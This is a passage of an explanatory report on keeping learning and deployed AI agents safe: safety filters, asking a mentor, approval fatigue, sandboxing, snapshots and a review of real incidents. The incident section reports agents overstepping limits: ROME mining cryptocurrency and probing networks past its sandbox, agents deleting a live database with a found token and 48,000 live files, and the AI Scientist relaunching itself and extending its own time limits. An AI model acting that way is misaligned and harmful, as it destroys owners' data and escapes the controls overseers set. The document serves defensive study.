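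Accurate predictions on average don't guarantee an effective safety layer. Dalal and colleagues compared records in which one random action continued for a whole episode with records that had a new random action at each step. The first kind gave more accurate predictions but a less effective safety layer. A server's history may have the same weakness if the previous controller rarely changed anything.

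### An agent that relies on its filter

An agent that trains behind a filter may never learn to act safely without it. If the filter silently replaces every dangerous action with a good one, the agent loses no reward by proposing dangerous actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield that corrects the agent's choices must stay on after training, even if the agent receives a penalty for each correction.

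The usual reply is to treat the agent and the filter as one inseparable system. Oh and colleagues prove their main result only for an agent that runs behind the same filter in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter throughout, so that the agent learns tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions. Keeping the two together seems reasonable as long as the filter is at least as dependable as the machine. If the server's filter crashes, the server should reject all the agent's actions until the filter restarts.

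Designers can also reduce the policy's dependence on the recovery controller. Yang and colleagues subtracted a point of reward for every step under recovery control, and recoveries became rarer during training. Daneshmand and colleagues tested their finished policies with recovery switched off. On Ant, SafeExplorer's policy fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for PPO's. On Go1, SafeExplorer's policy earned less reward without recovery than with it, so it still depended somewhat on the controller. An owner can run the same test in a simulator to see how much damage a failed filter would cause.

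### A filter that blocks too much

A filter that blocks every action is safe but useless, and milder overblocking is common. When Yang and colleagues tried Recovery RL on a robot walking with its feet close together, the robot didn't fall, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps in the first round of training. At that rate, the agent on the server would make only about 350 of the day's 1,440 decisions itself. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that excessive caution does the most harm where rewards are high, because it prevents the agent from learning about the best options.

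Oh and colleagues blame overcautious filters rather than filtering itself. They prove that with a perfect filter, one that intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set, an agent that learns the best policy behind the filter performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limits. Filters can also speed up learning, since the agent spends less time on failures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent learning to control a drifting car improved faster with a predictive filter, and the filter had to correct it less as training went on.

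No filter on a real server is perfect, so the owner has to choose where to be cautious. Yang and colleagues' simulations suggest that predicting further ahead works better than tightening the filter's limits. Extending the prediction from 0 to 20 steps cut falls from 551 to 204 and lowered the reward by about 6%. Halving the permitted sideways and rolling speeds cut falls only from 335 to 275 and lowered the reward by 57%. Frequent interventions are therefore a reason to improve the filter's predictions before changing its limits.

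## Asking a person before an unfamiliar action

No filter's model covers everything a live system might do. In a situation outside the model, the agent can ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy) what to do. The mentor's time is limited, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

### What asking can guarantee

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it the action the mentor believes is right. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The payoff of a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. With a payoff of 0.9999 each minute, the server agent would have an 87% chance of getting through a day without catastrophe.

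The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people find out only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding disaster in all T rounds minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

For that to be possible, an answer has to be useful in more than one situation. They therefore assume local generalisation:

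|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. If the mentor has told the agent what to do when 40% of memory is free, taking the same action at 41% is almost as safe as asking again.

Even so, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof constructs a world with one reading between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. A wrong action carries an average risk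 of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

The number of sections has to be chosen carefully. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, local generalisation makes the risk from each mistake so small that an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of surviving. The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds.

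The agent fails in this world because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose instead the agent knows that the mentor restarts a service whenever free memory is below some fixed level. If the mentor restarts it at 10% and leaves it alone at 20%, the agent is unsure only about the levels in between. The usual measure of this complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the possible policies could produce every combination of answers. For the restart rule it is 1, because no fixed level leads to a restart at 20% but not at 10%. In the proof's world, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

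Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking both fall towards zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated on a few values. The result also holds when an adversary picks the situations one by one, if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite. Their algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. It asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds and lowers the weight of candidates that would have answered differently from the mentor, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks when the situation is too far from every one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, which limits the harm from each mistake. As T grows, the agent makes more mistakes in total, but the harm from each one falls faster than their number rises.

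### Earning reward as well

An agent that avoids catastrophe can still be useless, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a world with traps and no resets. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses from then on counts against it. Local generalisation now applies to the effects of actions, so copying the mentor's answer from a similar state must give nearly the same chances of reaching each next state as the mentor's own choice would.

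The proof splits the lost reward into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in those states. The earlier guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones that represent the chance of moving to particular states. The agent's chances of reaching any group of states therefore stay close to the mentor's. The total loss is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. That regret shrinks as T grows, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

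The algorithm asks a very large number of questions. With n readings and T rounds, it asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of the rounds. With one reading, that is 10% over a week of one-minute decisions. With the server's four readings, it is 34% over 30 days, or about 495 random questions a day, and the run would have to last 19,000 years for the fraction to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

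### Asking when there is much to learn

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They designed Mentee to leave all exploration to a mentor. Mentee keeps probabilities for how the world might work and how the mentor might behave. The more it expects the mentor's next steps to change those probabilities, the more likely it is to hand over control. The expected change is called information gain. For an action that either works or fails, with all success rates equally likely at first, the first trial yields about 0.28 bits on average. After 100 trials, half of them successful, the next yields about 0.007 bits.

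Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If it kept deferring to the mentor at a steady rate, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible, so its chance of deferring falls to zero. By then it can predict what the mentor's policy would earn and would notice if its own plan earned less. So in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and may do better.

The researchers tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where every trap was, which made this an easy case, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred on 6.7% of steps. At that rate, it would defer about 96 decisions a day on the server.

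Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe, but it can still destroy the system while following its own plan. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by making the agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible. After many good rewards, it sees little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1. With L = 1,000, a predicted 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 from then on is enough to trigger this.

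For a large enough L, the agent's own plan provably never causes a given type of event before a mentor has caused one. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so the guarantee is most useful for disasters that are simple to describe. The agent also avoids new things that would be beneficial, and no computer can run the exact version of it.

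### A rule for the server agent

The server's owner can still use the distance rule from Plaut's algorithm. The agent rescales each of its four readings so that the normal range runs from 0 to 100. The distance between two states is the largest difference in any reading. Before taking an action, the agent finds the nearest state in which the mentor chose that action. If the distance to that state is above a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and stores the answer.

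Suppose the agent wants to enlarge the cache with the clock at 50, free memory at 40, jobs at 30 and response time at 45. The mentor once enlarged it when those values were 50, 65, 20 and 40. The largest difference is 25, in free memory, so the agent asks before acting with a threshold of 20 but not with a threshold of 30.

A threshold of 20 divides each range into five bands, which makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Two states in the same combination are at most 20 apart, so one answer covers them all, provided the mentor agrees with the proposed action. This gives an upper limit on the number of questions:

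| Threshold | Most questions about one action | Average per day over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 256 | 9 |
| 20 | 625 | 21 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 333 |
| 5 | 160,000 | No useful limit, as the agent makes only 1,440 decisions a day |

The real count should be lower because the readings are correlated and most combinations never occur. But most of the questions will come in the first few days. The owner can estimate the number of questions beforehand by applying the rule to a month of recorded readings. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, poses a similar problem because the agent must learn when to ask without access to the expert.

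With a high threshold, the agent asks fewer questions but takes more risk. If the chance of permanent damage from a borrowed answer can rise by at most 1 in 1,000 across the full range of distances, one at a distance of 20 adds at most 1 in 5,000. Fifty such answers could use up the owner's 1% limit on permanent loss.

### A mentor who is wrong or slow

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's reliability. If one answer in 10,000 destroys the server and the agent asks 20 questions a day, the chance of losing the server within 30 days is about 6%. Keeping that chance within the 1% limit would require the mentor to make no more than about one fatal error in 60,000 answers.

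Learning from a trusted controller can also make an agent perform worse. Berthelot (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared methods for learning with the help of an imperfect controller and found that none was best in every setting. One method, IBRL, did worse with a nearly optimal controller than an ordinary learner did without one. Methods that used the controller in training and then handed control to the agent collapsed when the controller was poorly tuned. The owner should therefore measure how well the controller performs before letting the agent learn from it.

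A correct answer may also come too late. If the mentor takes 20 minutes, the server may be in a different state by then, so the agent has to check the distance again before using the answer. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which is always safe in this setting. The paper proves that if the agent always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, its expected loss can be infinite. If every situation is far from familiar ones, the agent can't learn safely, because abstaining reveals nothing about what acting would have done. Between these extremes, an agent that acts only near familiar situations can bring its average loss towards zero. On the server, even doing nothing can be unsafe, so the fallback controller should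 run the server while the agent waits.

### Approval by habit

Many language-model agents ask a person to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

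Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that classifier, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, but low stakes don't easily explain why the rate fell during a session.

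Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 coding agent users. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among the rest, a gap that remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents.

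Some approval requests don't tell the user enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

For the server, a threshold of 10 could produce hundreds of questions a day, far more than the number at which the testers had almost stopped catching dangerous commands. A threshold of 20 or 25 is probably safer because the mentor is more likely to read the questions, even though each borrowed answer is riskier.

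The server agent should describe the state, list the available actions and let the mentor pick one, as in the theory, rather than ask for a yes or no to an action it has already chosen. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person might never carry out a complicated, dangerous series of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission requests also show whether the user could recover from the action. The owner can check whether the mentor is paying attention by occasionally including a harmful option that the server would never carry out.

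### Familiar readings in an unfamiliar situation

The distance rule can fail even with an attentive mentor. Suppose that at two in the afternoon the mentor stops a background job that is rebuilding a search index. At two in the morning, all four readings match the afternoon's, but the job now running is the nightly backup. The distance is zero, so the agent stops the backup without asking, whatever the threshold.

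Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a perfect measure of the distance between states, which is much like needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the distance measure has to treat them as far apart.

The owner can add a reading that shows whether a backup is running, but at a threshold of 20 this doubles the limit on questions from 625 to 1,250. It also helps only with hazards that the owner has thought of. Random questions can reveal other hazards, but slowly. If the agent asks in 1% of familiar states and the dangerous one occurs for one minute each night, it has only a 26% chance of asking during that minute at least once in 30 days.

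## What software agents have broken so far

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations and small robots. Meanwhile, people have given language-model agents access to live systems, and some of those agents have done real damage. ROME, the agent in the main training case, was still learning, but the other agents described here had parameters that stayed fixed as they worked.

### ROME

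A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source model for programming and similar work with software tools, and described it in *Let It Flow* (2025). During reinforcement learning, ROME attempted tasks by calling tools and running code, and the training program updated the model's parameters according to the results. ROME worked inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments with rules about which outside addresses each could reach.

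During training, a model opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used training processors to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks neither asked for this nor required it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that was probing the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the alert times with their training logs. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the model had started these actions itself.

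The first warning came from the firewall, not the training curves. This makes sense if the curves mainly tracked reward, because an agent that passes a task's tests can earn the same reward whether or not it also mines cryptocurrency.

The mining took computing time away from training and raised costs, but the team gives no figures for either. Lost computing time can't be recovered. The researchers then built training scenarios with hidden hazards, along with examples of safe behaviour. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* adds that they tightened the model's restrictions, and that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The details therefore rest on the team's own account, which is fairly credible because the researchers were reporting a failure of their own security, although the story also advertises how capable their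 model is.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its accident happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its task was routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

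According to Crane, the agent ran into a login credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete command. Within nine seconds, the command erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says he didn't know it could also delete data.

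Crane doesn't explain how he noticed, but he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway says it later recovered everything (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), and Crane agrees (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The recovery came two days after the deletion, according to Mallett (2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). PocketOS could not have counted on a recovery. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and an employee replied on Railway's support forum that the same delete command was immediate and permanent (*Postgress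 volume lost*).

Crane writes that every Railway token carries full authority. Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project, or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. A token that worked only in staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But none of these limits would restrict a token to one kind of action, such as managing domains, as Crane wanted.

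Crane also reports that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule he quotes forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that keeps a project's version history. The rule's wording doesn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, though doing so clearly goes against its spirit.

### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had taken 103 seconds to delete 48,218 files from a live project that analysed historical stock options data. The post is no longer online, but TechRadar covered it in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs to do on copies of the files and told it to leave the originals alone, and the first ten jobs went well.

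The last job was to rebuild the mirror, a test copy of the project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

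The agent discovered the damage and told the developer only after the script had finished. If the script ran at an even pace, it deleted about 540 files a second. A monitor that checked once a minute, as often as the server agent acts, would first have detected the problem after about 32,000 deletions.

The script also destroyed much of the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy elsewhere. This account comes only from the developer, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost.

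### Sakana's AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, released in 2024 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, did milder damage. It used existing language models to think up machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft papers about the results. It could edit its own experiment code and ran with very little isolation from the rest of the computer.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, report that in one run their agent wrote code that relaunched the program, and the number of processes grew until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of the model it was training after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. They describe no lasting loss from these incidents.

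Runaway processes would be a serious problem for the server agent, because they can multiply much faster than it can stop them. The agent can stop at most one job a minute. If a background job starts a copy of itself every minute, and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 jobs after ten minutes.

### What caused the damage

Four explanations compete: the agent had too much access, it confused a test system with a live one, its reward pushed it towards the harmful action, or the model simply judged badly. The cases support them to different degrees:

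| Case | Too much access | Test and live confused | Pressure from the reward | Weak judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Some support | None | Possible | Unclear |
| PocketOS | Strong | Strong | None | Strong |
| 48,000 files | Strong | Some support | None | Strong |
| AI Scientist | Strong | None | Weak | Some support |

Blaming the damage on excessive access is partly true by definition, since an agent can't damage what it can't reach. It is still useful to ask whether each task needed the access. At PocketOS, the agent was working on a test system and didn't need any power over the live database. The agent that rebuilt the mirror had to delete files, but only in the mirror. The AI Scientist needed storage and processes, but not unlimited amounts. ROME is harder to judge, because its sandboxes did have network rules and the team doesn't explain how the traffic got past them. Access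 also explains only how much damage an action could do, not why the agent chose it.

Confusion between test and live systems is the explanation that best fits the PocketOS incident. When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it said it had guessed that this would affect only staging. That answer is weak evidence, because a language model can later produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the original choice. But the sequence of events is consistent with the answer, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

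Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between production and staging even when the software treats them alike, whereas agents often don't. Railway had a reason to emphasize the agent's mistake, since its own system had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The test systems were also not fully separate from the live ones. PocketOS kept a token that gave control over live data where an agent working on staging could find it. The mirror had 614 links into the live project, so a careful person could have made the same mistake there.

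ROME is the only one of the four cases in which a reward was changing the model at the time. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but the reward may not have favoured mining. The model could have tried it by chance, since a model in training chooses its commands partly at random. If mining had a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in any episode, a million episodes would produce about ten cases even if the reward did nothing to encourage it.

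The second explanation seems more likely. Mining didn't help with the tasks, and the alerts followed no clear pattern over time, whereas a behaviour that the reward favoured should have become more common during training. The team's account omits how many episodes involved mining and what rewards they earned, so it doesn't settle the question. A better test would be to give the model the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning and count the violations.

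The AI Scientist's attempts to extend its own time limit look like reward gaming, but its models were not being trained at the time, and their goal came from written instructions. Earlier training may have taught such models to push past obstacles to finish a task. That would fit the PocketOS agent's response to a mismatched credential, but none of these cases tests that explanation.

Weak judgment explains the choice of action better than the other three explanations do. Deleting a storage volume is a drastic response to a login problem, and the agent could have asked Crane first. The clean-up script could have listed the files before deleting them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a cruder error, in which the model mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup.

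This explanation has limits. It is easy to find bad judgment after any accident, and the agent with the mirror had just completed ten jobs without trouble. The explanation also gives an owner little to act on, since Crane was already using what he considered the most capable model available, and the two accidents with Claude Opus 5 involved a later model than his.

An owner should therefore restrict access first, even though broad access isn't the whole cause. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in the deployed cases whichever of the other explanations is right, and the owner can set them without knowing why a model chose a particular command.

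### Why the cases give no failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. Its tally is useful for finding cases to check, but it can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the harmless runs.

The failure rate would be about one in 5,300 if the 188 cases came from a million agent sessions, and about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. If owners make only one accident in 100 public, both rates are 100 times higher. The server's owner couldn't use any of these figures to check the 1% limit on permanent loss, because most of the sessions would involve agents with far more than eight possible actions. A usable rate has to come from tests that also count successes.

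The public cases are also an uneven sample. Companies have good reasons to keep accidents quiet, and a database that disappears in nine seconds is more newsworthy than a processor that wears out a year early. Several of these accidents involved Anthropic's models, but that doesn't show that those models are more dangerous than their competitors. They might be the models most developers use for this kind of work.

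Some reports also blame an agent for damage it may not have done. In October, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, covered a claim that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*) and blamed human error and a failed backup (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*). The denial is also only one party's word, but a count based on the first headlines would have included this case.

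Even a real incident can stay on record with the wrong outcome. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists significant data loss, but Crane and Railway both say the data was recovered.

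## Limiting what a software agent can reach, and making its actions reversible

After accidents like these, an owner can limit what the agent can reach and arrange for someone to undo its actions. The server agent needs little of this because it has only eight actions. But suppose the owner replaces it with a language-model agent that has a command line, so it can also edit configuration files, install packages and write its own tuning scripts. Nobody can list everything that agent might run, so the limits have to hold for any command.

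### From a disposable copy to a spending cap

The owner starts with a disposable copy of the server. Anything worth keeping goes into a few named folders, and the owner can rebuild the rest from a standard image. *TenonAgent* (2026) gives conditions for rebuilding safely between any two actions. Each action must run as a fresh process and finish, no later action may depend on a background program that an earlier one started, and the record of the agent's progress must be stored outside the copy. The copy also mustn't contain links to the original, like the ones through which an agent deleted 48,000 live files.

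The copy then needs an isolated machine. The main options differ in what they share with the host, the computer they run on:

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What a runaway agent can still damage |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The operating system, and every file the restrictions leave open | Any file its account may change, and other programs' speed and memory if there are no quotas |
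| Container, a group of processes with its own view of the files and network | The kernel, which is the core of the operating system | Its own files and any shared folders. If the kernel has a flaw, also the host and neighbouring containers |
| MicroVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel | The hardware, through a layer of virtualisation software | Its own kernel and files, and any shared folders. The host only through a flaw in that layer |

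Stronger isolation takes more computing resources. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek isolates agents during training. One DeepSeek computer can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs, which also start more slowly. DeepSeek mostly uses containers for programming tasks and microVMs for security tasks. According to *Sandman* (2026), the team behind the Kimi models used containers managed by Kubernetes for Kimi K2 and microVMs for Kimi K3.

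A microVM can fail too, because the virtualisation software may have flaws, as Vercel's *microvm vs container* points out. Isolation failed at several leading AI laboratories in 2026. Even when isolation works, it doesn't protect an outside account if the agent has the password.

The agent's account should have only the rights its task needs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three levels of access: reading files and logs, editing and testing inside the sandbox, and full access to things like the network, passwords and deployment. A person must approve full access. An agent that starts other agents could pass its rights on to them, but DeepSeek's platform doesn't let anyone grant a right they don't hold or a quota larger than their own.

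The operating system should enforce these rights. Many agent programs instead check the text of each command against a list of patterns, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that such filters contributed to 52 of its 290 reports. If the list forbids the usual delete command, a short Python script can delete the same file. A command on the approved list can also do harm because of its arguments. A list is still an easy way to catch obvious mistakes, but a rule that protects a folder from every program is much more reliable.

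The agent should have no access to passwords or keys for live systems, because nobody can make a leaked key secret again. Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the same study. If a test needs a password, the owner can create one that works only on the copy.

Network access should be blocked by default, with named exceptions. For example, DeepSeek's platform can allow downloads from the main Python package library and block them from the JavaScript one. The owner should also log refused connections, since ROME's cryptocurrency mining was discovered through firewall alerts.

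Memory quotas are hard to set because an agent's memory use can spike briefly far above its average. Linux offers a soft limit, above which it slows a group of processes and reclaims memory from them, and a hard limit, at which it kills processes. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 programming tasks. In the most extreme one, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. A hard limit at the peak would reserve memory that sits idle nearly all the time, and one near the average would kill the agent mid-task. The bursts last a second or two, so a monitor that checks once a minute would miss most of them.

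Zheng and colleagues propose setting a separate limit for each command. If the server has 16 GB of memory and its websites need 11, the owner might limit the agent to 4.5 GB in total and any one command to 4 GB. A runaway test is then killed while the agent keeps running, because the agent's own program needs only about 185 MB. Limits on disk space, processor time and the number of processes would have contained the AI Scientist's runaway copies and saved models.

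The agent's spending also needs a cap, because a cheaper model can cost more in total if it keeps retrying. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services. On one set of problems, a repair attempt cost an average of $6.11 with GPT-4o and $9.38 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which took four times as many steps.

### Snapshots

Even within these limits, the agent can ruin the files it is supposed to work on. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully recover.

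A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment so that somebody can return to it. The fastest methods freeze the data instead of copying it and write later changes somewhere else, so going back means discarding those changes. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives snapshot times of 0.1 to 10 seconds for copying a folder, 0.2 to 2 seconds for the memory of a microVM, and 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for file systems with built-in snapshots.

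If a tuning program has loaded a bad configuration into memory, restoring the old file isn't enough. A program left running will keep using the bad settings and may later save them over the good ones. DeltaBox therefore saves files and memory together, storing only what changed since the last snapshot. In replays of recorded programming sessions, it restored an earlier state in about 2 milliseconds. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of the total time, compared with 39–51% for other methods. That speed matters for an agent that tries many branches and undoes most of them, but a server's owner can manage with slower restores.

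Suppose the owner takes a snapshot every 10 minutes, and the agent waits 5 seconds for each. That makes 144 snapshots and 12 minutes of waiting a day, or 0.8% of the time. If something goes wrong at a random moment, going back to the latest snapshot loses five minutes of work on average and ten at most. Other intervals compare like this:

| Interval | Waiting per day | Average loss per restore | Total per day with one restore | Total per day with six restores |
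|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 120.5 minutes | 123 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 26.5 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 182 minutes |

The total is lowest when the interval between snapshots is about √(2ct), where c is the time per snapshot and t is the average time between restores. That is about 15 minutes with one restore a day and about 6 minutes with six.

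The table's figures apply only if somebody notices the damage at once. If nobody notices for 35 minutes, the three or four newest snapshots contain the damage, and the owner loses 40 minutes of work on average. Restoring a snapshot also erases what everyone else did in that time. If the server runs a shop that takes three orders a minute, the restore deletes 120 orders.

It is better to undo only the agent's changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a file system that keeps those changes apart from the real files until a person accepts them. The agent can't accept them itself. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, agents noticed and undid the harm in eight. In the other three, the harm looked like part of the job, but a person could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as those without it and interrupted the user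 less.

### Deletions and backups

A system can also hide deleted data for a period before destroying it. STRATUS, for example, moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. But hidden data still takes up space. If the agent clears 2 GB of temporary files a day and the owner keeps them for 30 days, the hidden files grow to 60 GB. The owner needs that much space, and should make sure the agent can't shorten the period or empty the backup store when the disk fills up.

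Backups also need to be out of the agent's reach. Git's history offers little protection because it sits in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, and PocketOS lost its newest backups because they shared a volume with the live data. It is safer for a separate machine to log in to the server and fetch the copies. The server then holds no key to the backups, so an agent with full control of the server can't reach the old ones. The owner should keep several generations, since the newest backup may already contain the damage.

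### Transactions that a failed check undoes

With snapshots alone, somebody has to notice the damage and decide to restore an earlier state. A transaction automates that decision by grouping actions and keeping their effects only if a check succeeds.

In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) built a simple version for single commands. It runs harmless read-only commands directly and blocks known destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores the copy if the command reports an error. All 80 trials, 20 for each of four kinds of outcome, went as intended. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mainly because the system had to copy 250 MB. But if a command deleted the wrong folder without reporting an error, the system would treat it as a success and keep the deletion.

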